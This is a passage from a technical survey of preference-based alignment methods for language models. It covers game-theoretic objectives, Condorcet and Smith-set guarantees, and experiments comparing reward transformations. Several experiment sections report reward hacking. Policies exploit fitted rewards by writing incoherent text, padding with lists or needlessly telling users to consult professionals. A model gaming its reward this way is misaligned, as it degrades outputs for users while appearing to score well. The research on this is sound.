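Pukdee and colleagues also show that if the winning and losing responses for a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋, the preferences in the dataset follow Bradley–Terry exactly, with reward log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)). A developer satisfies this condition by pairing outputs of a strong model with outputs of a weak one and labeling the strong model's output as the winner. The reward then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak one to produce a response, which may not be what raters care about. The condition fails if someone creates the winner by editing the loser, as with the corrected spelling in the birthday example. Pukdee and colleagues consider this a warning sign that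 Bradley–Terry may be misspecified.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) connects Condorcet cycles to the previous section's measure of misfit, the sum of the log-odds around a triangle of responses. It gives less weight to cycles whose closest contest is near 50–50, since they are inherently ambiguous. A cycle of majorities always makes the sum nonzero, because all three log-odds have the same sign, but the sum can also be far from zero without a cycle. In the birthday example, the sum is 4.6 even though the majorities are consistent. Checking a dataset for cycles can therefore miss serious violations of Bradley–Terry.

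A model with more than one number per response can represent such preferences. Bertrand and colleagues propose a rating with two numbers per player, called a disc decomposition. When the main component of a game is transitive, each player has a strength u and a positive consistency v, and player i beats player j with probability σ(v_i·v_j·(u_i − u_j)). A player with low consistency has a close to even chance against everyone. In the birthday example, giving A, B and C strengths of 4.6, 2.3 and 0 and consistencies of 0.009, 2 and 1 reproduces all three preferences and puts A first.

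They tested the method on games with different proportions of additive and cyclic structure, hiding 20% of the results and predicting them from the rest. Elo's predictions were essentially perfect on a purely additive game. Its typical error in win probability was about 0.10 when the game was three quarters additive and one quarter cyclic, and 0.28 when it was purely cyclic. The two-number rating was nearly exact on both the purely additive and purely cyclic games, but no better than Elo on the three-quarters additive one. Adding a second pair of numbers per player reduced the typical error there to 0.03.

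Bertrand and colleagues recovered a fully transitive structure from human chess games, using only pairs of players with more than 80 games against each other. Human StarCraft II games looked less transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games. Raters' preferences between responses are harder to check this way because few datasets contain many labels on the same pairs. Wills and colleagues list an estimator for the triangle sums as future work, and Pukdee and colleagues expect their independence condition to be difficult to test on data as complex as text.

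## Transformations when the opponent is optimized too

Instead of drawing the opposing response from a fixed μ, we can let an adversary choose it. The adversary is a second policy π' that tries to make the first one score as low as possible, so the objective becomes

maximize over π the minimum over π' of E_{y∼π, y'∼π'}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y'))].

A solution is a policy with the highest guaranteed score against any adversary. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) work out which choices of Ψ give this game good properties. They leave out the KL penalty, allow Ψ to decrease in places, and assume that the preference probability between two different responses is never exactly one half.

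### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced the game with Ψ set to the identity. The policy's payoff is the probability that raters prefer its response to the adversary's, and the adversary's payoff is one minus that. Both players face the same problem, so neither can guarantee itself more than ½, and there is always a policy that guarantees ½. If both players use such a policy, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

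The objective no longer contains μ. Munos and colleagues also replace the reward model with a preference model that takes both responses as input. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its predictions don't depend on how often the developer sampled each pair, whereas the rewards in a Bradley–Terry fit do.

An example with three groups of raters illustrates the difference. One group prefers y2 to y1, another prefers y1 to y3, and the third prefers y3 to y2. Each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the groups are equally large, the average preferences form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives each response a third of the probability. If the first group shrinks to 32% and the others grow to 34% each, the equilibrium moves only to 34%, 34% and 32%. RLHF without a KL penalty would always produce y1 in that case, but would always produce y2 if the first group were slightly larger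 than the others.

Voting theorists already knew this equilibrium as a maximal lottery, which *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) describes as the equilibrium strategy of a game whose payoffs are majority margins. Halpern and colleagues point out that adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect a maximal lottery. Adding copies of the misspelled birthday message would therefore not help the correctly spelled one, although it does under the Borda rule. Near-copies can still change the lottery, however close they are to the original.

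### When the game returns a Condorcet winner

Shi and colleagues prove that the game always returns a Condorcet winner when there is one, and nothing else, exactly when

**Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t > ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t < ½**.

To see that the condition is enough, let c be the Condorcet winner. A policy that always produces c scores at least Ψ(½) against every adversary. Now take a policy that sometimes produces something else, and let the adversary always produce c. The policy scores Ψ(½) when it produces c and less otherwise, so its guaranteed score is below Ψ(½).

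Two responses are enough to show that both parts are necessary. Suppose a beats b with probability t. If Ψ(1 − t) were at least Ψ(½), always producing b would guarantee a score of Ψ(½). Always producing a can't guarantee more, since the adversary can also produce a, so a would not be the only solution. If Ψ(t) were below Ψ(½), the adversary would respond to a with b, and the policy could raise its guaranteed score by occasionally producing b.

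A nondecreasing Ψ meets the first part automatically, so it fails only if it is flat just below one half. With a fixed opponent, a continuous Ψ had to be flat above one half to guarantee that the Condorcet winner came first. In the version of the birthday example where 80% of raters prefer the joke to either sincere message, with a uniform μ, the identity ranks the joke first and the logit ranks a sincere message first. In the game, the optimal policy produces the joke every time under both transformations.

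Chen and colleagues prove that when Ψ is the identity, some fixed μ also ranks the Condorcet winner first. A μ that almost always produces the winner works, but a developer would need to know the winner to choose it.

The condition also shows how accurate a preference model needs to be. Shi and colleagues treat the model's errors as another transformation of the true preferences. If the model predicts ½ for a response against itself and puts every other preference on the correct side of ½, the game's solution is still the Condorcet winner, however wrong the predicted margins are. But the model can easily put a close preference, such as the joke's 51–49 win, on the wrong side.

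### When the policy stays in the Smith set

If preferences form a cycle, there may be no Condorcet winner. The Smith set generalizes the idea to the smallest nonempty set of responses that each beat every response outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set. If a, b and c form a cycle and all three beat d, the Smith set is a, b and c.

For a Ψ that is continuous at ½, Shi and colleagues prove that every solution stays within the Smith set exactly when Ψ meets the Condorcet condition and

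**Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t**.

Liu, Long and colleagues had already proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) that the identity has this property. The equation requires that, relative to a tie, a win by a given margin adds as much to the score as a loss by the same margin subtracts.

Under this equation, any policy scores exactly Ψ(½) against a copy of itself, so the best guaranteed score is Ψ(½). Suppose an optimal policy sometimes leaves the Smith set. The adversary can copy the policy but produce only its responses from the Smith set, in the same proportions. When the policy stays in the set, it averages Ψ(½) against this adversary. When it leaves the set, it faces a response that beats it and scores less. Its overall average is then below Ψ(½), so it wasn't optimal. (If the policy never produces a response from the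 Smith set, the adversary can use any member.)

The equation can fail in two directions, and either can lead the policy to produce a response outside the Smith set. First suppose that Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) < 2Ψ(½) for some t. Let a, b and c form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability t, and let d lose narrowly to all three. Against an adversary that produces a, b and c equally often, each of the three scores an average of (Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) + Ψ(½))/3, which is below Ψ(½). Always producing d guarantees almost Ψ(½) if its losses are narrow enough, so the policy chooses d.

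The losses don't have to be very narrow. Under the logarithm with t = 0.9, the average for a, b and c is log 0.356. If d wins 40% of comparisons with each of them, it gets log 0.4, which is higher, so the optimal policy always produces d, even though 60% of raters prefer each of the other three to d.

Suppose instead that the sum is too large, as for Ψ(q) = −log(1 − q). Take two three-way cycles, with every member of the first narrowly beating every member of the second. The policy scores higher on average from lopsided contests within a cycle than from narrow wins over the other cycle. It therefore does better by using the same cycle as the adversary, while the adversary does better by using the other one, so both end up mixing the two. If each member of a cycle beats the next with probability 0.9, and the first cycle beats the second with probability 0.6, the policy uses the less popular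 second cycle 18% of the time.

We can now check each transformation, for preferences strictly between 0 and 1:

| Transformation | Finds a Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) compared with 2Ψ(½) | Stays in the Smith set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Yes | Equal | Yes |
| Logit | Yes | Equal | Yes |
| Arcsine | Yes | Equal | Yes |
| Threshold, with a tie worth ½ | Yes | Equal | Yes |
| Logarithm | Yes | Smaller | No |
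| Identity capped at ½ | Yes | Smaller | No |
| −log(1 − q) | Yes | Larger | No |

The threshold function jumps at ½, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but Shi and colleagues prove the result for it separately. They also show that a function with a jump doesn't always need to satisfy the equation. If it takes one value below ½, a higher value at ½ and a still higher value above ½, the solution stays in the Smith set even if the middle value isn't halfway between the other two.

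The logarithm and the capped identity also fail a weaker requirement, that the policy should mix several responses when there is no Condorcet winner. Among continuous functions that meet the Condorcet condition, those with a sum of at least 2Ψ(½) satisfy this weaker requirement. In the example with d, the sum falls below that bound, and the policy puts all its probability on a single response.

### The mixture still depends on Ψ

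Consider again the cycle in which a beats b with probability 0.6, b beats c with probability 0.6, and c beats a with probability 0.9. Add a response d that wins 49% of comparisons with each of the others. The solutions are:

| Transformation | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Logit | 13.5% | 73.0% | 13.5% | 0% |
| Threshold | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
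| Logarithm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For the first three transformations, the probability of each response a, b or c is proportional to the margin Ψ(p) − Ψ(½) between the other two. With the identity, the margins are 0.1 for b over c, 0.4 for c over a, and 0.1 for a over b, so the probabilities of a, b and c are in the ratio 1 : 4 : 1. With the logit, the margins are 0.405, 2.197 and 0.405. Response b gets the most weight because only a beats it, and a is risky to produce when c beats a so often.

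If the preference for c over a rises from 0.9 to 0.99, b's share rises to 71% under the identity and 85% under the logit. Under the identity, b's share can never exceed 71.4%, but under the logit it approaches 100% as the preference for c over a approaches 1. A single near-unanimous preference can therefore remove most of the variety even when the policy stays in the Smith set, and even though 60% of raters prefer a to b.

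When Ψ satisfies the equation behind the Smith result, both players have the same optimal policies, so a developer can simplify training by having one model play against itself. With the logarithm, the players' optimal policies can differ. In this cycle without d, the policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 10%, 69% and 21%, while the adversary gives them 21%, 69% and 10%.

Zhang and Ranganath consider a game in which the opponent maximizes its own transformed win rate instead of minimizing the policy's. The two games are equivalent if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) is constant. With the logarithm, this sum is −1.39 when each player wins half the time and −4.62 when one wins 99% of the time, so a lopsided contest lowers the players' combined payoff. Zhang and Ranganath see no reason to rule out such games, since one player's gain need not be the other's loss when the aim is to satisfy raters.

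Horwitz and colleagues use risk measures that avoid this complication, because adding a constant to every payoff adds the same constant to the score. They prove that both players then have the same policy at the regularized equilibrium, so training a single model is enough.

A preference model can also break the symmetry if its predictions for the two orders of a pair don't add up to one. Shi and colleagues note that several models in use, including the one from Munos and colleagues, don't guarantee that they do.

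### The KL penalty weakens the guarantees

Munos and colleagues also study a regularized game, which penalizes each player by τ times its KL divergence from π_ref, and prove that it has a unique equilibrium. The Condorcet and Smith results don't apply directly to this game, because every response that π_ref can produce has nonzero probability at the equilibrium. Shi and colleagues leave the analysis of regularized games to future work.

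The original birthday example (joke A, sincere message B and misspelled copy C) shows how much the penalty can matter. With the identity as Ψ, a uniform π_ref and τ = 1/4, the equilibrium gives A 38%, B 48% and C 14%. The penalty keeps some probability on C, and B gains from beating it. A overtakes B only when τ is below about 0.079, and producing A 99 times as often as B requires τ ≈ 0.002. If μ were fixed and uniform instead, B would stay ahead at every τ.

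### Preference matching is impossible

A developer might want the policy to reproduce the spread of opinion among raters instead of finding a winner. Under Bradley–Terry, the preference-matching policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(y)). If raters split 51–49 between two responses, it produces them 51% and 49% of the time. In the blue-sky example, it produces A, B and C about 51%, 34% and 15% of the time. The game with the identity or the logit as Ψ always produces A, the Condorcet winner.

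These aims also conflict outside games. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proves that no rule can satisfy both Condorcet consistency and its axiom of population-proportional alignment, and proposes a compromise rule that can be adjusted to favor one or the other.

Shi and colleagues ask whether some other Ψ could make the game's solution match the target. They prove that it is impossible for any payoff with these properties:

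- For two different responses, the payoff is a smooth function f of the ratio between their target probabilities.
- The function f doesn't depend on the target or on the number n of possible responses.
- When both players produce the same response, the payoff is a fixed constant C.

No single payoff of this kind makes the target the only solution for every target that gives all responses positive probability. Under Bradley–Terry, the ratio of two responses' target probabilities equals the odds that the first is preferred to the second, so the theorem covers every smooth Ψ, whether or not it is increasing.

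The proof starts from the fact that if the target is the only solution, it must score the same against every response the adversary could produce. This must remain true when the target shifts a little probability from one response to another. For five or more responses, that restricts f to the form f(x) = C₂/x + k·log x + C₃. (Shi and colleagues rule out the logarithmic term with a limit that isn't valid for functions unbounded at zero, but the next step removes it anyway.) The target's score against a response with target probability π_j is then a constant plus

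(C + (n − 1)·C₂ − C₃)·π_j − k·log π_j.

This must be the same for every response, so k = 0 and C₃ = C + (n − 1)·C₂. Since f can't depend on n, C₂ must be zero. Every payoff then equals C, so every policy is a solution.

Shi and colleagues leave open whether a Ψ that is continuous but not smooth could work. The Condorcet result rules this out for the nondecreasing functions in ΨPO. If Ψ meets the Condorcet condition, the game produces only the response with the highest reward. If it doesn't, Ψ is flat just below one half, and with two nearly tied responses every policy is a solution. The question therefore remains open only for functions that decrease somewhere.

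Matching becomes possible if the payoff may depend on n, the number of possible responses. One such payoff gives the policy n − 1 when the two responses are the same and −(1 − q)/q when they differ, where q is the preference for the policy's response over the opponent's. For a language model, n counts every possible text, so it is enormous and usually unknown.

The theorem also doesn't cover games with a KL penalty. If Bradley–Terry holds, π_ref is uniform and τ = 1, the solution of the regularized game with the logit is exactly the preference-matching policy. A uniform distribution over all possible texts is useless as a reference for a language model, but the penalty can be changed. Shi and colleagues cite work by Xiao and colleagues, who achieved preference matching in RLHF by modifying the regularization term.

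## Experiments on language models

The earlier sections mostly describe policies at the exact optimum. Language model training rarely reaches it, so Ψ also matters because it affects how easy the objective is to optimize. Experiments tend to mix this effect with others, since changing Ψ at a fixed τ also changes the effective strength of the penalty, and many studies replace the training loss or the preference data at the same time.

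### A direct test of three transformations

Zhang and Ranganath trained a language model on the ΨPO objective itself, setting Ψ to the identity, the logarithm or the logit. They used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the datasets HH-RLHF (HH) and OpenAssistant (OASST), in which people ranked several responses to each prompt. They first fine-tuned the model on all the responses in a dataset and used the result as both π_ref and μ. Then they maximized the objective with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF. PPO updates the policy in small steps and trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward.

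Human labels don't show the true preference probabilities, so Zhang and Ranganath replaced the raters with a judge, which was another copy of Pythia-2.8B, trained to predict people's choices. They treated its probabilities as the true ones, both when relabelling the data and when measuring win rates. For training, they took the preference probabilities from the judge, from a less accurate model that also compared two responses directly, or from a Bradley–Terry reward model. The last two were between 80% and 85% accurate.

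Four values of τ (0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1) bring the total to 72 combinations. For each transformation, the table shows the highest win rate against the starting model across the four values of τ, with the reported error in brackets.

| Dataset and source of preferences | Identity | Logarithm | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, pairwise model | 69.9% (1.0) | 67.0% (0.8) | 69.2% (0.9) |
| HH, Bradley–Terry | 69.9% (1.0) | 49.5% (0.6) | 70.5% (0.9) |
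| HH, judge | 68.4% (0.9) | 52.7% (0.3) | 55.1% (1.1) |
| OASST, pairwise model | 64.9% (1.3) | 62.0% (1.4) | 65.1% (1.2) |
| OASST, Bradley–Terry | 62.0% (3.6) | 63.1% (3.5) | 66.7% (1.2) |
| OASST, judge | 66.7% (1.3) | 60.2% (3.7) | 53.7% (2.9) |

The identity leads in three rows and the logit in the other three, often by less than the reported errors. Averaged over all sources and values of τ, the identity leads on HH with 62%, followed by the logit with 57% and the logarithm with 46%. But on OASST the logarithm leads with 60%, followed by the identity with 57% and the logit with 56%. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that no transformation is systematically better. Their statistical tests on each pair of transformations gave p-values between 0.54 and 0.87.

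Training loss predicted the win rate much better than τ or the source of preferences did. Its rank correlation with the win rate had a p-value of 0.00008, compared with 0.13 for τ and 0.97 for the source of preferences. Zhang and Ranganath infer that how well the objective is optimized matters more than which optimum it has.

Some runs clearly failed to optimize their objective. With the identity as Ψ, the judge's probabilities and τ = 1, the policy won only 45.1% of comparisons on HH. The starting model wins 50% against itself and has no KL penalty, so this run ended with a worse objective value than the starting model, at least on the test prompts. The shortfall from the optimum is larger at smaller τ. If the judge ranked all responses strictly, the exact optimum for the identity at τ = 0.1 would win about 90% of comparisons. The judge's preferences are less clear-cut, so the true optimum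 would win less often, but no identity run at τ = 0.1 won more than 69.9%.

### Why the test can't settle the question

The runs that share a source of preferences nearly isolate Ψ, but the row for the Bradley–Terry logit also differs in implementation. With the logit, the score against an opponent is r(y) − r(y'), and Zhang and Ranganath dropped r(y') because it doesn't affect the optimum. Dropping it also removes noise, since each training step used only one sampled opponent. The identity and the logarithm don't allow a similar shortcut.

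They tested this shortcut's effect separately. On HH at τ = 0.001, keeping the opponent's reward lowered the win rate from 70.5% to 51.8%, a bigger change than most of the differences between transformations, even though both versions implement the same objective. With the opponent's reward kept, the best logit run on HH had a win rate of 68.7%, slightly below the identity's 69.9% instead of slightly above it. On OASST at τ = 0.1, keeping the reward raised the win rate from 66.7% to 73.1%.

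The runs also compare transformations at equal τ. Near even preferences, the identity at τ = 1 is about as strongly regularized as the logit at τ = 4. This helps explain why no identity run at τ = 1 won more than 54%, while one logit run won 69%. Choosing the best τ for each transformation partly corrects for this, but the values tested are a factor of ten apart, so the best value may lie between them.

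To simulate stronger opinions, Zhang and Ranganath multiplied the judge's log-odds by five, which turns a preference of 0.6 into 0.88 and one of 0.75 into 0.996. The transformations differ most at such extreme values. A response that originally had a 25% chance against its opponent now scores 0.004 under the identity and about −5.5 under the logarithm and the logit. With a single opponent per step, the logarithm and the logit give PPO much larger and more variable rewards than the identity does. This may be why these two transformations did poorly with the judge's own probabilities on HH, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

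The evaluation used 100 prompts per dataset. If each prompt contributes one comparison, a win rate of 70% can have a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points, well above the errors reported for HH. Using the same prompts for every model makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise. The results may also contain a misprint, because three identity runs on HH, with three different values of τ and two sources of preferences, all have a win rate of 69.94% and an error of 0.99.

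### The logarithm at matched KL

In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran an earlier test that handles τ better. They compared the raw Bradley–Terry reward, which corresponds to the logit, with its log-sigmoid transform, which corresponds to the logarithm. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO on the HH data, using a 220-million-parameter reward model. For each reward, they varied τ and plotted the win rate against the KL divergence that training reached.

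The log-sigmoid reward gave a higher win rate than the raw reward at every level of KL divergence, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This held whether the judge was a larger reward model that the policy had not trained against or a prompted PaLM 2 model. Comparing at equal KL largely removes the effect of scale, so this is good evidence that the shape of Ψ mattered. For helpfulness, τ ranged from about 0.09 to 0.29 with the raw reward but from 0.02 to 0.14 with the transformed one, so a comparison at equal τ would have been misleading.

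One of the two measures favours the logarithm by design. For helpfulness, a response counted as a win if the larger reward model scored it above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses. The log-sigmoid reward uses the same reference point, so maximizing it comes close to maximizing the measure itself. But the result held at other percentiles, and for the other measure PaLM 2 compared each response with an ordinary response from the starting model.

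Wang and colleagues also looked for known shortcuts that a policy can use to get high scores from a reward model. Policies trained on the raw reward increasingly wrote lists when the goal was helpfulness, and increasingly told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional when the goal was harmlessness. The log-sigmoid reward substantially reduced both behaviors.

Subtracting the reference reward without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected, because the reference reward is a constant that cancels within each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference reward made results worse, which fits the earlier point that each prompt's rewards contain an arbitrary constant.

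Wang and colleagues tested the shape of the transformation most cleanly by combining rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. They sampled up to 191 responses per prompt and returned the one with the highest combined reward. This involves no policy training, so neither τ nor PPO can explain a difference in results. Adding the log-sigmoid rewards produced more responses that were above the starting model's median on both qualities than the best weighted sum of raw rewards did. The result supports using the logarithm to combine goals. This method can't test the logarithm on a single reward, because any increasing transformation would select the same response as the raw reward.

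### The identity as a bounded reward

Fu and colleagues tested the identity as Preference as Reward (PAR), which averages the sigmoid of the reward gap over reference responses. They trained Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, with PPO on about 33,000 prompts, using a KL coefficient of 0.005 for every method. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for response length. In this test, a language model compared each policy's responses to a set of instructions with those of the starting model. MT-Bench scores run from 0 to 10.

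| Reward | What it changes | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw reward | Logit | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid | Logarithm | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | Identity | 70.8% | 5.06 |
| Divided by running standard deviation | Scale only | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Divided by running range | Scale only | 67.0% | 4.88 |

The raw reward led to severe reward hacking, in which the fitted reward kept rising while the text became incoherent or ignored the question. PAR avoided this, and so did dividing the raw reward by the range between its lowest and highest values so far. This division is linear, so it keeps the logit and effectively raises τ. Dividing by the standard deviation is also linear but shrinks the reward less, and it failed. Raising the KL coefficient for the raw reward from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Most of PAR's advantage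 over the raw reward in this table could therefore come from a larger effective τ.

Longer training gives better evidence for an effect of shape. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second epoch, the win rate of the range-scaled reward fell while PAR's stayed high. Near even preferences, PAR's sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 per unit of reward, so if the rewards spanned more than four units, the range-scaled reward started with a stronger effective penalty than PAR and still did worse later. The sigmoid's saturation at high rewards would explain this.

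The fitted rewards were also least reliable at high preference probabilities, where the logit is largest. The win rates measured by the judge rose with the preference probabilities implied by the reward model, but the relationship weakened above a probability of about 0.8. This supports the argument that a fitted reward can't distinguish very good responses from slightly better ones. The finding concerns errors in the reward model, so it isn't evidence against using the logit when the true preferences are known.

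The log-sigmoid's poor result doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' findings. Fu and colleagues' coefficient of 0.005 is a quarter of the smallest τ that Wang and colleagues used for the log-sigmoid on helpfulness, and the two studies used different reward models. At a fixed small τ, a reward that works well at moderate KL may let the policy move too far. The sigmoid did as well with one reference response per prompt as with ten, so using a single reference response doesn't always hurt results much.

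### When the algorithm removes the scale

Fu and colleagues also explain PAR's success by its effect on the critic. Large rewards are hard for the critic to predict, and its errors destabilize the policy updates. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the quantity the critic predicts, but at their discount factor of 0.999 the bound is one million, which is far too loose to explain the effect. The training curves are more convincing because they show a smaller and steadier critic loss under PAR.

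Experiments on HH-RLHF tested the explanation with four base models and several algorithms. PPO with the raw reward collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B but not on Qwen3-4B. With advantage actor–critic, which also uses a critic, Gemma2-2B's win rate fell to 40% under the raw reward, compared with about 74% under PAR. PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no critic. On Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with the raw reward, while PAR ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B, the raw reward did slightly better than PAR, at 84% against 81%.

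GRPO differs in another way that matters for Ψ. Because it centres and rescales the rewards within each group, any change in the scale of Ψ cancels before the policy update. Suppose a group contains four responses with rewards of −4, 0, 2 and 4, and the opponent has reward 0. The raw rewards span 8 units and their sigmoids less than 1, but GRPO turns them into similar signals:

| Reward of the response | −4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
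|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, after normalization | −1.52 | −0.17 | 0.51 | 1.18 |
| Identity, after normalization | −1.52 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.02 |

A comparison under GRPO at equal τ therefore comes much closer to testing shape alone. PAR has a smaller effect under GRPO than under PPO, which is consistent with much of its effect under PPO having come from scale. The difference could also come from PPO's critic, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations.

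Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint's win rate. Its main benefit is that the win rate stays high for longer, so the exact stopping point matters less. Model judges measured most of these win rates. Two of the researchers rated 200 of the comparisons, and they agreed with the judge on about 75% and with each other on 78%.

### Pairwise win rates as rewards

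Several recent methods use GRPO and reward each response by the share of the other responses in its group that it beats. This reward estimates the identity score from a few opponents, with the current policy as μ, so the opponents improve along with the policy.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) contains a controlled test, although on an image generator rather than a language model. It kept the same reward model but replaced the scores with win rates, computed by comparing the scores of every pair of images in a group. Training on the raw scores made the images drift towards a dark style that the reward model scored highly, and training on the win rates substantially reduced this drift.

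The reward model stayed the same, so the difference came from how its scores were converted into rewards. In ΨPO terms, counting which score is higher applies the step function to the fitted preference. GRPO's normalization doesn't undo this transformation. If four images score 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.95, the normalized raw scores are −0.74, −0.57, −0.41 and 1.72, so only the outlier gets a positive value. The normalized win rates are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Using win rates limits the credit for an extreme score, but it also magnifies the small differences among the first three images.

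*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes pairwise win rates as a baseline for training on long-form answers, alongside judges that score each answer separately. The two approaches differ both in the transformation and in what the judge sees, since a pairwise judge sees two answers at once. An advantage for either approach therefore could not be attributed to Ψ alone. Comparing all pairs also takes a lot of computation, since a group of eight answers needs 28 comparisons.

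The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar choice in training a large language model with GRPO. A language model compared each response with an anchor response, and rewards were based on its verdict. These rewards worked better than scoring responses separately, which produced scores that covered only about a quarter of the reward range within each group. They also worked better than "preference logits", which gave nearly the maximum reward even when the responses differed little or not at all in quality.

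A reward with a maximum can't be the log-odds, which are unbounded, so despite the name, the comparison isn't between the identity and the logit. The more likely problem is that the judge was overconfident. If each verdict is either a win or a loss, the reward takes only two values, and GRPO's normalization gives the same result for every strictly increasing Ψ. The system then learns from average win rates, whichever such Ψ its developers apply to the verdicts.

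A preference model that outputs log-odds for each pair allows a cleaner comparison. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in a simple case, its method reduces to GRPO with each response's average log-odds against the rest of the group as the reward. This reward is the logit score with the current policy as μ. Converting each log-odds to a probability before averaging would give the identity score from the same model and samples, so the two versions would differ only in Ψ.

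### Self-play on probabilities and log-odds

The choice of Ψ also arises in self-play methods. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) introduced SPPO, which uses each round's policy as both μ and π_ref in the next round. In the formulation from *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), each round fits τ·log(π(y)/π_t(y)) to the average probability that y beats the current policy π_t, minus a constant. Apart from approximations to that constant, this is ΨPO with the identity as Ψ, solved again in each round.

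Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, use log-odds in place of probabilities. Their General Preference Model represents each response by a vector and computes the log-odds of a pair from the two vectors. Like the two-number ratings for games in an earlier section, it can represent cycles. It also needs to process each response only once, so comparing K responses takes about K evaluations of the network instead of about K². Their training method, General Preference Optimization, resembles SPPO but fits the policy to average log-odds. (It is unrelated to the family of losses with nearly the same name.)

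At the same τ, the two methods take steps of very different sizes. Suppose one response beats the current policy's responses 99% of the time and another does so 60% of the time. In one round, the log-ratio gap between the two responses changes by 0.39/τ under SPPO and by 4.19/τ with log-odds, which is 10.7 times as much. The usual factor of 4 accounts for part of this, and the remaining factor of 2.7 comes from the shape of the logit. A test that used the same τ for both methods would therefore mostly compare step sizes. These steps also accumulate from round to round.

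Zhang and colleagues report that their preference model predicts cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while a Bradley–Terry model does no better than chance. They also report that training with their model gives better results on AlpacaEval 2.0 than training with Bradley–Terry models. Both results concern the preference model, so attributing a gain to the log-odds would require training SPPO and General Preference Optimization with the same preference model and comparing them at equal KL divergence.

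SPPO also uses a different loss from IPO. IPO constrains only the difference a − b, where a and b are τ times the log-ratios of the winning and losing responses, so both probabilities can fall together. SPPO instead pulls a towards 1/2 and b towards −1/2, which *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* presents as an advantage when each prompt has few labelled pairs. On an isolated pair with one label, this gives a log-ratio gap of 1/τ, twice IPO's target. Comparing the two methods at equal τ therefore changes both the loss and the effective penalty, even though Ψ is the identity in both.

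### IPO against DPO

Experiments that compare IPO with DPO are an even less direct test of Ψ. The methods have different losses, and when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't hold, DPO doesn't optimize the logit form of ΨPO. If each pair has only one label, the results depend mainly on how large training makes each log-ratio gap.

In the 2024 studies described earlier, IPO beat DPO in Calandriello and colleagues' online experiment but reached a similar peak win rate in Tang and colleagues' comparison. Online training generates new responses throughout, while with fixed datasets both methods face the problem of unlabelled responses.

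*Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) evaluated its methods in a way that could hide IPO's expected advantage. It trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on question-answering pairs labelled by GPT-4, with DPO and IPO among the baselines. After each epoch, GPT-4 Turbo compared the policy with the starting model, and the paper reported each method's highest win rate across epochs. Taking the maximum ignores any decline after the best epoch, but the main argument for IPO is that it limits overfitting late in training. The maximum also favours methods whose results vary more between epochs.

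A fairer test would plot win rate against KL divergence throughout training, for several values of τ. Training loss can't replace this measurement, because Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss doesn't always mean a higher win rate. They extend the argument to other losses on labelled pairs, including IPO's, and use it to explain mismatches between loss and win rate in earlier studies, among them Rafailov and colleagues' work on over-optimization.

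A small example shows the mismatch for both methods. Suppose the starting model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. Raters prefer A to B 70% of the time and prefer each of them to C 90% of the time, but the dataset compares only A with B. If training changes these probabilities to 15%, 5% and 80%, A becomes three times as likely as B. This lowers the DPO loss at τ = 1 and the IPO loss at τ = 1/4. But the trained model now mostly produces C, and its win rate over the starting model falls from 50% to 27%.

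Accuracy on labelled pairs has the same weakness. Im and Li evaluate preference optimization by whether the log-ratio gap has the right sign on new pairs. In the example, the gap between A and B has the right sign, so the policy would be counted as correct on that pair. The measure also can't distinguish transformations that give gaps of different sizes but the same sign, and gap size is the main difference between IPO and DPO on an isolated pair.
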